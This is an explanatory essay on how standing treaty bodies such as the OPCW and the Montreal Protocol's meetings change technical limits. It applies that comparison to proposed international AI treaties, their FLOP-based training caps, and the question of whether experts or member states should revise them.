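# Standing review bodies in multilateral treaties and their use for AI technical standards

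## What a standing treaty body is and how it changes technical rules

A standing treaty body is a permanent organ that states create by or under an international agreement. Unlike a conference that dissolves after agreeing a text, it meets regularly to review how states are carrying out the treaty and, where the treaty allows it, to change the technical rules. Such bodies exist for chemical weapons, shipping, the ozone layer, trade in endangered species and many other subjects. Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such bodies because the proposed limits are numbers that will need changing.

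When a treaty fixes a technical limit, such as a list of chemicals or a standard for ships' equipment, the technology can change so that the limit covers too little or the wrong thing. If the only remedy is a new text that states must ratify (accept formally, often after a vote in parliament), the remedy can take many years. In November 1991 the Assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted an amendment to the agency's founding convention that entered into force in December 2008 (IMO, 1991). The United Nations Treaty Collection gives a registration date of November 2002 for another amendment, which the Assembly adopted in November 1993. The 1991 amendment only gave a committee a firmer place in the convention, so the 17 years may reflect lack of interest more than opposition. When a change needs ratification, a government can delay it by doing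 nothing.

Drafters usually respond by dividing the treaty. *International Treaty Features Potentially Applicable to a Future Pandemic Treaty* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) describes the common pattern, in which the main text holds the principles, core obligations and institutions while annexes hold the technical detail. An easier amendment procedure can then apply to the annexes alone. Another method is to begin with a framework convention, a treaty of broad commitments, and add detailed protocols later. *International Health Law in Perspective* (Phelan and Pillai, 2021) assigns a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties to develop the rules after the first text is in place. Both methods require a body that continues to work after the initial negotiations end.

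### The organs

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and its full set of organs. The highest is the conference of the parties, in which every member state has one vote. It meets once a year unless it decides otherwise, adopts the budget, elects the executive council and appoints the director-general. The OPCW's tasks also include reviewing scientific and technological developments that could affect the convention. The conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to seek agreement, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

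The executive council takes decisions between meetings of the full membership. The conference elects the council's 41 members by region for two-year terms. Sixteen of the seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industry in their region, which keeps the countries with the most to regulate well represented. Decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28. The council is also the first to handle a suspected breach. It consults the state concerned, can ask it to correct the situation within a set time, and can bring the matter to the conference. It takes particularly grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

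The technical secretariat, the permanent staff under the director-general, does the daily work. Its inspectors carry out verification, and it must tell the council of any doubt about compliance that it could not resolve with the state in question. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The Scientific Advisory Board gives advice but makes no decisions. The director-general appoints its members for their expertise, after consulting the states, and they serve as individuals, not as delegates.

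Many environmental treaties have a lighter arrangement, with a conference, a small secretariat and some committees. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, traces this arrangement to the agreements that followed the 1972 Stockholm Conference on the Human Environment, and attributes it to economy rather than to a wish for weaker institutions. Lawyers still disagree about whether a conference of the parties is a recurring diplomatic conference or an institution with some independence from its members. Fitzmaurice thinks it can be either, depending on the subject and on whether states must confirm a decision before it binds them.

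### Four powers

A treaty can give a standing body any of four powers without giving it the others.

An advisory body assesses evidence and makes recommendations. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a leading example, along with its rule that its reports should inform policy and never prescribe it. Some advisory bodies later gain more power. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands originally made its conference purely advisory, but the parties later deleted that wording and made the conference responsible for overseeing implementation.

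The power to set or change technical rules goes further, and whether a conference has it depends on the treaty's wording. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention lets its conference take the decisions necessary to promote effective implementation. The legal scholar Gruszczynski, whose analysis Fitzmaurice follows, finds that this does not let the conference bind states to new obligations, because nothing in the text grants that power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, by contrast, required the conference to define "rules" for emissions trading, and Fitzmaurice takes that word to suggest binding force.

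A conference can also change what a rule requires without changing its text. A European protocol on sulphur obliged its parties to cut emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993. The parties' plenary body later agreed that the cut had to last beyond that year. According to Fitzmaurice, this interpretation seriously affected findings that certain states were in breach. She concedes that in some cases interpretation and amendment are almost impossible to tell apart.

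Reviewing compliance means collecting reports, sometimes inspecting, and judging whether a state has kept its obligations. Kummer Peiry observes that states strongly dislike sanctions from international bodies. Many compliance bodies can therefore only advise. In arms control, by contrast, large specialised organisations do the checking. A treaty may also have one body make the finding and another decide the consequence. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, a committee of ten parties examines the case and the meeting of all parties decides.

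A standing body can also extend or end a restriction. A treaty may set an expiry date, so that the restriction lapses unless the body renews it, or it may keep the restriction in force until the body finds that a stated condition holds. With an expiry date, the states that want to keep the restriction must assemble a majority, whereas without one, the states that want to end it must do so.

### FLOP and compute thresholds

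An AI treaty needs limits that states can write down and check, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify, a safety test or a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) carry systemic risk. A draft international agreement on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) also sets its limits as compute thresholds.

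The total number of operations is the number of chips, times the speed each one sustains, times the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second together. They reach 10²⁵ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Proposals use training computation as the measure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. A rule about dangerous abilities would be closer to the real concern, but developers and inspectors can test for abilities only once a model exists, and by then the danger may exist too. A developer, however, knows the amount of computation in advance from the plan for the training run, and an inspector can compare the plan with the chips on site and the electricity they draw.

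A compute threshold is still only a proxy for a model's abilities, and it becomes outdated. Better training methods achieve the same abilities with less computation, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question, and a threshold that counts only the main run misses both. The threshold can be too strict as well, if evidence shows that models above it are safe. A treaty with a compute threshold therefore needs a procedure for changing it.

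### Four ways of changing a rule

Suppose 100 states have a treaty that caps the training of any one AI model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Their conference votes to lower the cap to 10²⁴, with 75 states in favour, 10 against and 15 abstaining. The treaty's procedure for changing the cap determines which states must observe the lower one, and when.

**Amendment with ratification.** The conference adopts a text, then each government takes it through its national procedure and deposits an instrument of ratification, the document that records its consent. Once enough states have done so, the amendment enters into force, normally for those states only. *Mechanisms for Amending the Protocol on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2006), a comparison by legal experts for the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), describes this as probably the most common procedure. According to the comparison, its advantage is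 that administrations and legislatures can examine a change fully before they consent. The disadvantage is that the process takes time.

If the imaginary treaty requires two thirds of the parties to ratify, as the pollutants protocol does, the lower cap needs 67 ratifications. If only 60 of its 75 supporters ratify, it binds nobody. Once the 67th state ratifies, those 67 states have a cap of 10²⁴ and the other 33 keep the old one.

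Some treaties depart from this pattern by making amendment easier or harder. Under the text of the IMO convention, an amendment enters into force for all members a year after two thirds of them accept it. Amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention also bind all parties, but a single negative vote at the amendment conference defeats a proposal, and an adopted amendment enters into force only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

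**Majority decision binding all.** States cannot stop the change once it passes the vote. They consented in advance by joining a treaty that allows such votes, and the change takes effect for every party after a fixed interval. The ten opponents must observe the lower cap or leave the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol has a procedure of this type, called adjustment, for substances it already controls. As UNECE sets out, the parties first seek consensus. As a last resort, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The decision normally enters into force after six months. Adding a new substance still requires ratification.

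Fitzmaurice regards powers of this sort as true international legislation, and thinks the Montreal Protocol may be the only environmental treaty that grants them explicitly. The UNECE experts list three more treaties in which a decision binds all parties without ratification: two European protocols on air pollution and the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals. But all three require consensus for such a decision, so a single party can block it. Of these examples, only the Montreal Protocol allows the parties to outvote a state and still bind it.

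Under **tacit acceptance**, the conference adopts a change and sets a date, and the change takes effect on that date unless enough states object beforehand. IMO's *Conventions*, the agency's account of its treaties, says the agency devised this procedure after the two-thirds rule had led to long delays. In its convention on safety at sea, an amendment to most of the technical annexes fails if more than one third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

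Under a one-third rule, the ten opponents are too few to block the lower cap, and it binds the fifteen abstainers even though they did nothing. As Fitzmaurice describes the procedure, an objection usually also exempts the state that makes it, so the new cap binds the other 90 states.

Under **change with opt-out**, a change binds every state except those that declare, within a set period, that it will not bind them. In the ozone convention, an annex takes effect six months after its circulation for every party that has not objected, and a party that objected can accept it later. States keep full control of their obligations but must act to stay out, and Fitzmaurice notes that political pressure may discourage them from doing so. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent organic pollutants, has a hybrid system in which a state may declare on joining that changes to the core annexes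 will bind it only if it ratifies them.

Tacit acceptance and opt-out, which lawyers often treat as one procedure, produce the same result with ten objectors but different results when opposition grows after the vote. The table compares ten objections with forty.

| Procedure | States under the lower cap if 10 object | States under the lower cap if 40 object |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | None until 67 ratify, then only those that have ratified (at most 90) | None, since at most 60 will ratify |
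| Majority decision binding all | 100 | 100 |
| Tacit acceptance (more than one third can block) | 90 | None |
| Change with opt-out (no blocking number) | 90 | 60 |

Some treaties mix the last two. Under the pollutants protocol, a party can opt out of a change to certain annexes, but the change takes effect only if at least sixteen parties have not opted out.

Uneven coverage would probably matter more for AI training than for many other subjects, because a developer could move a training run to a state that had kept the higher cap. This is a reason to make each change binding on every state. But a state that can opt out of one change has less reason to leave the treaty, and a state that leaves is not bound by any cap.

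There is also disagreement about which rules the quick procedures should cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its simpler procedure for administrative or technical changes to its annexes, and uses it for all changes to its list of chemicals. But Fitzmaurice points out that annexes, though often technical, can also involve controversial political issues, such as lists of prohibited substances or of protected animals and plants. Changing a compute cap is technical in form, but lowering it tenfold could stop a country's leading companies from training their next models, and that country's government would be unlikely to see this as a decision for technicians.

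### Four positions on who should decide

Proposals for AI take four positions on who should hold these powers. The first would let a technical body change the limits itself, on the ground that governments are too slow. The second would leave every binding decision to the member states and limit experts to advice. The third would create a standards body without a treaty, so that work can begin before governments have agreed on one. The fourth would rely on national rules, with international bodies that only assess and advise. The proposals therefore differ on whether AI needs a binding treaty. Those that include one differ on whether experts or governments should make the final decision, and on whether a new limit may bind a state that voted against it. They also differ on how to end a restriction, since a body that can tighten a cap quickly may also be able to lift it quickly. *International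 AI Institutions* leaves open whether a new body should decide by consensus or by majority, and what rules should govern changes to its mandate as AI develops.

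## The case for a technical body that can change AI limits itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. It has published two draft treaties that would let a technical body change compute thresholds. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), keeps the first draft's numerical limits but rebuilds its institutions around a coalition led by the United States and China. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined a global moratorium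 with principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

The argument for giving a technical body this power begins with the harm a mistake could cause. MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition draft names catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, nobody could correct a limit after it proved too loose. Nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years.

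Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. Both drafts restrict research into more efficient training, but their drafters expect some advances to get through. They therefore want a body that follows the research closely and can lower a threshold at short notice, without waiting for governments to ratify the change.

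### The limits

Both drafts prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is slightly below the computation used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap would have ruled out new training on a scale that several developers had already reached. Scher and colleagues consider this prudent because it leaves a margin in case training methods improve.

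The limit for post-training, or further training of a finished model, is 10²³ FLOP. This lower limit is aimed at existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of them. Governments cannot recall the released weights, but they could stop anyone from training those models much further.

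Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no approval.

The fourth limit requires states to keep any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI chose the number to fit the training limits. On its assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴, which would make such a training run impractical.

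*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls these numbers guesses that need further study. It adds that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

### Who decides in each draft

The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three main organs as the OPCW. *Article III* gives every party a vote in a conference, which sets overall policy and oversees the budget. The executive council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten by region. Most council decisions need only a majority, and the permanent members have no veto.

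The coalition draft creates two organs, an executive council and a Coalition Technical Body, but no conference. The council starts with the United States and China as members and decides by consensus. Each council member can veto the technical body's actions. Other states can join the coalition without joining the council.

| | Book draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Role of all parties | Conference at least once a year, one vote each | May recommend amendments and attend reviews |
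| Executive council | 15 members | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Majority for most, two thirds to appoint or recall the director-general | Consensus |
| Technical body | Technical secretariat under a director-general | Coalition Technical Body under a director-general |
| Approval of a run above 10²² FLOP | By the agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | By US and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |
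| Funding | All parties | Council members |

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the number of deciding states small. The United States and China lead the field, so an agreement cannot work without them. They also argue that an agreement responds faster when fewer parties have to approve a change.

The argument from speed is open to doubt, because the voting rule matters as much as the number of voters. In the book draft, the council has 24 hours to reach consensus on a proposed change and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough to change a threshold, and neither the United States nor China can block the change alone. Two governments can confer more easily than fifteen, but the coalition's rules stay as they are when the two disagree, and each state that later joins its council brings another veto.

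The argument about power is stronger. A government whose companies lead the world in AI has little reason to join a treaty that would let six other states stop those companies' training runs. The coalition draft removes that obstacle but lets either government block any lasting change.

### How a threshold would change

If the technical body wants to lower the cap on new training from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the ordinary procedure is for its staff to prepare the change and the director-general to propose it to the council. Under the book draft, a majority can accept the change after 24 hours, but under the coalition draft, either the United States or China can veto it.

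The coalition draft is unclear about what happens if a council member does nothing. Article III lets the technical body "propose" changes, which suggests that the council must approve each one. Article XIV lets the technical body "change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands until a member objects. If one government took six months to answer, the old cap would apply in the meantime on the Article III reading, but the new cap would apply on the Article XIV reading.

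If delay would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research before the council acts. The change takes effect immediately and lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

For example, the director-general might lower the cap on 1 March, when a developer is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The run exceeds the new cap and has to stop. Under the book draft, if all 15 council members vote, eight can keep the lower cap in force. Under the coalition draft, if one of the two governments withholds its approval, the cap returns to 10²⁴ at the end of the month and the developer can ask to resume. A government may be able to block the change sooner, since its general veto seems to cover emergency changes too.

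On its own, the technical body can therefore change a limit for at most a month, unless the director-general can renew the change, which neither draft settles. A director-general who reissued the same cap every 30 days would hold a lasting power that the council had declined to grant. The council could respond by recalling the director-general, which takes two thirds of the votes in the book draft and consensus in the coalition draft.

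Neither text restricts the emergency power to tightening the limits, though it is hard to think of a case in which failing to loosen a cap would pose a security risk. Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a safeguard because short-term pressure on one government cannot weaken the limits. But the same rule can also keep a cap in place after better training methods have made it too loose, so a deadlocked council relaxes the limits in practice.

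Thirty days is also short for a change to hardware rules. Developers can stop a training run as soon as they receive the order, but chips have to be found and moved. Both drafts give states 120 days to bring their clusters into monitored facilities when the treaty begins. If the director-general cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to 8, the change could lapse before many owners had complied. Lowering the training cap may also require lowering the chip limit, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach a cap of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in about seven months.

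The notes to the coalition draft cite precedents for each article. For numerical caps, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. According to the notes, precedent shows only that states can agree to such a mechanism and does not guarantee that it will work for AI. In both treaties, governments fixed the caps in the text and gave no official the power to change them. The notes cite no precedent for the director-general's emergency power, so the case that it is feasible rests on argument alone.

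### Model tests as evidence for a change

Under *Article XIII* of the book draft, the technical body can gather evidence for revising the thresholds by requiring tests of any model that a developer has trained in a declared run. The coalition draft has almost the same text. The body's own officials conduct the tests, at its facilities or in monitored data centres. *Article IV* also gives them information about how the developer made the model. The advance report on a run must include the training code, and officials get supervised access to the data and can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

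Scher and colleagues want the tests to show what abilities a given amount of computation now produces. If this year's models at 10²³ FLOP matched last year's at 3 × 10²³, the officials would know that efficiency had tripled and could propose a lower threshold. They would also look for gains that need no training, such as a new prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important task. Inspecting the training data could reveal that a developer was preparing a model to automate AI research. If a run looked dangerous while in progress, the technical body could order a pause without changing any threshold.

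Such tests would produce better evidence for lowering a cap than for raising it. Models just below the cap exist, and officials can examine them for dangerous abilities. To show that the cap is stricter than necessary, officials would need safe models trained above it, and the treaty prohibits training new ones. Exemptions could provide a few, because both drafts allow larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluation, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The book draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council for these runs, and the coalition draft makes them subject to a veto. But officials would learn little about the risks of a general model from one built for a narrow medical task.

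The tests also miss models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, because developers do not have to declare them. The authors regard these models as harmless so far, but accept that this could change if research advances despite the restrictions. The technical body would then have to learn of the danger from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or published work.

### Changing the treaty text

Under *Article XIV* of the book draft, any party can propose an amendment to the main text, but a third of the parties must support it before formal consideration begins. Every party must then accept the amendment (paragraph 4). However, if the council recommends a proposal, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days (paragraph 5).

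These two paragraphs can give opposite results. Suppose the treaty has 100 parties and the council recommends an amendment, which 60 parties accept in writing while 40 do nothing. The amendment fails under the fourth paragraph and passes under the fifth. A lawyer could try to reconcile the two paragraphs by treating silence as acceptance whenever the council has made a recommendation. The fourth paragraph gives some support to this reading, because it adds in brackets that there must be no negative votes.

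The drafters may instead have meant the fifth paragraph only for technical changes, which is how the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar silence procedure, but the article contains no such restriction. Its first paragraph already allows the technical secretariat to change definitions and methods with a majority of the council, and *Article III* allows the conference to revise annexes, so a silence rule for technical changes would largely duplicate these powers. On every reading, a single state can block an amendment by rejecting it in time. The uncertainty affects states that do not respond, because a government that assumes its silence counts as a rejection could be bound by the amendment.

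Scher and colleagues replaced this procedure with a much simpler one, in which an amendment takes effect once the council members agree on it. The council must send all parties the text and an explanation. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council can reject them. Two governments could therefore rewrite every other party's obligations, including the rules on who governs the agreement. Even under the Montreal Protocol, where a majority can bind the rest to an adjustment, every party has a vote. A coalition member that disagreed with an amendment could only accept it or leave, on 12 months' notice.

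The authors' commentary describes revisions of the main text as requiring substantial support from the parties, but the new article requires only the council's agreement. A smaller inconsistency is that the coalition draft omits restricted research from the list of matters on which the technical body can propose ordinary changes, although the article on research gives the body that task. Negotiators could easily fix both inconsistencies, and the authors expect governments to redraft the whole text. But states would rely on these clauses mainly when they disagreed about a change, and unclear wording would then give each side a legal argument for its position.

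### Power, secrecy and political will

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, because a government could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training and records of who works on AI. They argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also suggest safeguards, including multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

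This reply compares the agreement with no agreement, so it does not show that two states should hold the power instead of fifteen. The change from the book draft to the coalition draft also reduced the multilateral control that the authors recommend. They answer that any workable agreement must reflect the actual distribution of power, and that the council can expand. The council can also invite other parties to its discussions. In the meantime, a developer in Brazil or France would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for any run above 10²² FLOP. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a party. The authors suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

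Officials could also misuse the technical body's powers by being too strict or too lenient. The council's review is meant to stop overzealous officials from imposing restrictions with little benefit. A veto is less useful against a technical body that gives in to pressure from governments or companies and proposes nothing when it should. In the coalition draft, a party outside the council could raise a concern about how the technical body was doing its work, but the council would decide how to respond.

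Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether a threshold was right, because the test results behind it would be largely secret. Under *Article XIII*, officials of the parties may learn which tests took place and receive a summary. The director-general can release details if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Some secrecy is justified, because the results could expose a company's methods, and a full account of how a small model acquired a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency also has a duty of confidentiality but still publishes regular, detailed reports.

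The coalition draft does not apply this secrecy equally. A separate article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The two governments that vote on a threshold would therefore see the full evidence, while the other states that had to obey the threshold might see only a summary. The book draft treats the parties more evenly. Under *Article IV*, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. It must then give every party enough information to judge the matter.

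It is also uncertain whether any government would sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In the conference version, published under the same title the following July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) again wrote that the political will was lacking. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss, and that a text prepared in advance would then be valuable.

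Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information, then notify each other of large training runs, and later negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement, with its technical body, would come only in the fourth stage. Until then, the two governments would have to set and revise any thresholds by ordinary negotiation, the slow method the technical body is supposed to replace. Scher and colleagues warn that verification becomes harder, and may become impossible, the further AI advances before an agreement takes effect.

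## The case for leaving decisions to member states, advised by experts

Opponents would keep the technical body but give it no power to change limits. Experts would assess the evidence and make recommendations, and governments would vote on them. The main argument for this arrangement is that a technical body cannot put a limit into effect itself. Governments pass the necessary laws, license the companies, pay the inspectors, and answer to voters when a factory or a data centre has to close, so a government that rejects the body's decision can leave it unenforced.

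Choosing a limit also requires a judgement that expertise cannot settle. Scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is, but whether to accept that risk depends on what people stand to gain and who would be harmed. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues object that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries now makes such choices about AI for everyone. Critics could raise a similar objection to a secretariat of a few dozen officials.

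The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for this view. Every country has ratified it, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018), although its members can outvote one another on binding limits.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, states agreed to take appropriate measures but set no limits. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) then required them to cut their consumption of CFCs, defined as production plus imports minus exports, to half its 1986 level. A two-thirds majority could still cancel this cut if the states in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

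The Protocol requires the parties to base each change to the limits on an expert assessment. Under Article 6, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), the parties must assess the control measures beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer. Another, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, reports on substitutes and their cost. In 2024 this panel had 21 members, including specialists from China, India, Egypt, Brazil and the United States. It published its latest annual report, UNEP's *2026 TEAP Progress Report*, in May 2026.

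Article 2(9) then lets the parties adjust existing limits, if necessary by the two-thirds vote that also requires majorities of both developing and developed countries. Under the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which includes all changes up to 2018, only the parties present and voting count towards these majorities. The secretariat must send out each proposal at least six months before the meeting. A change usually takes effect six months after the UN, which keeps the treaty's records, notifies the parties.

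Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries. A change needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. The developing countries have enough votes to reach two-thirds alone, but they cannot impose a change that most developed countries reject. Even if all 50 developed countries vote in favour, they need 51 developing countries to join them.

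The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the countries that used the most CFCs. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that when the parties replaced this rule with the double majority, they also gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply and created a Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs. If the money or technology did not arrive, a developing country could notify the secretariat, and nobody could start the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties had considered the matter. These terms support the argument about costs, because a panel of scientists could have recommended the same limits but could not have promised the money that made them acceptable.

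The parties have adjusted the limits at seven meetings since 1990. They also amended the treaty at four of these meetings, mostly to add substances. The dates in the table are for developed countries.

| Meeting | Procedure | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Adjustment and amendment | End of CFCs by 2000; carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Adjustment and amendment | End of CFCs brought forward to 1996; methyl bromide and HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) added |
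| Vienna, 1995 | Adjustment | End of methyl bromide by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Adjustment and amendment | End of methyl bromide brought forward to 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Adjustment and amendment | Bromochloromethane added, to end by 2002 |
| Montreal, 2007 | Adjustment | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Amendment | Hydrofluorocarbons added |
| Quito, 2018 | Adjustment | Small remaining uses of HCFCs allowed until 2030 |

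The six-month delay is closer to eight months in practice, because the UN needs time to send out the notification. The London adjustments, adopted on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency that compiles treaties. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives a similar interval for the Vienna meeting, from 7 December 1995 to 5 August 1996.

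### What still needs ratification

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the gases that the Protocol had banned. They do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Because the treaty did not yet control them, the parties could not restrict them by adjustment and had to adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. The first limits applied from January 2019, when most developed countries had to reduce consumption to 90 per cent of a baseline. These countries must reduce it to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2036.

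The Protocol gives states a reason to ratify such amendments. Under its trade rules, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, and the parties ban trade in the substance with that state. They can make an exception if their meeting finds that the state is complying anyway. States also need to ratify only once for each substance. After that, the parties can tighten the HFC limits by adjustment.

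Under an AI treaty on this model, member states could lower an existing cap on training computation by vote. But if developers started to gain dangerous abilities in a way the treaty did not cover, for example by running finished models for much longer on each question, governments would have to ratify an amendment before the treaty could restrict it. The treaty's ability to adapt would therefore depend heavily on how broadly the original text defined what it controlled.

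### A request for methyl bromide

The parties also vote on exemptions, which they discuss with the experts every year. Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to stop consuming it in 2005, and developing countries in 2015, except for uses that the parties agree are critical. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives two tests for a critical use. The lack of methyl bromide must cause a significant market disruption, and users must have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

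For 2023, Canada nominated 5.017 tonnes of methyl bromide, the same as the year before. A nursery on Prince Edward Island needed it to grow strawberry runners, the young plants from which other growers raise their crop. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines such requests. The meeting of the parties then authorised 4.65 tonnes, about 7 per cent less than requested. According to UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), Canada reported that it had used the full 4.65 tonnes and had no stocks left at the end of the year.

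The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say that it needs more information to assess the request. For example, Argentina requested 45.3 tonnes for its strawberry fields in 2017. Plastic films that trap the gas in the soil would let growers reduce the dose from 26 to 15 grams per square metre. The committee at first assumed that growers could adopt the films within two years, and recommended 35.71 tonnes. After Argentina replied that its growers needed longer, the committee allowed three years and raised its figure to 38.84 tonnes, 14 per cent below the request, UNEP reported at the parties' 2016 meeting. The amounts that the parties later approved for the same crop fell quickly, from 15.71 tonnes for 2019 (UNEP's *Decision XXX/9*) to 7.83 tonnes for 2020 (*Decision XXXI/4*) and 4.35 tonnes for 2021 (*Decision XXXII/3*).

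The committee (MBTOC) sometimes recommends the full amount a country requests. In 2012 Canada requested 11.02 tonnes of methyl bromide for flour mills, 22 per cent less than the parties had granted for the year before. The authorities had not yet approved the main alternative for contact with food, and MBTOC recommended the full amount. It usually agrees when a country requests less each year and gives enough evidence that it still needs the gas.

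The requests almost disappeared over twenty years. For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 nominations totalling 18,700 tonnes. For 2025, only Canada submitted one, for 2.85 tonnes. The parties approved it in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's commitment not to submit another for 2026.

The early results were less impressive. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the parties had exempted more than 15,000 tonnes for industrialised countries in 2005, the first year of the ban. The United States alone was allowed 37 per cent of its baseline, up from the ordinary limit of 30 per cent in 2003 and 2004. This comparison overstates the increase, since stocks could supply part of the exempted amount, but the United States had clearly persuaded other governments to soften the deadline. The parties did approve less than it requested in every year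 from 2005 to 2013, though often only slightly less. A US court later declined to treat such decisions as enforceable law.

The experts' limited role has other drawbacks. The committee needs the parties' approval to change the standard assumptions it uses to judge requests. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to declare their stocks of methyl bromide, and the committee believes that about 1,000 tonnes may be unreported as a result. It has suggested wider reporting in several reports, but only the parties can require it.

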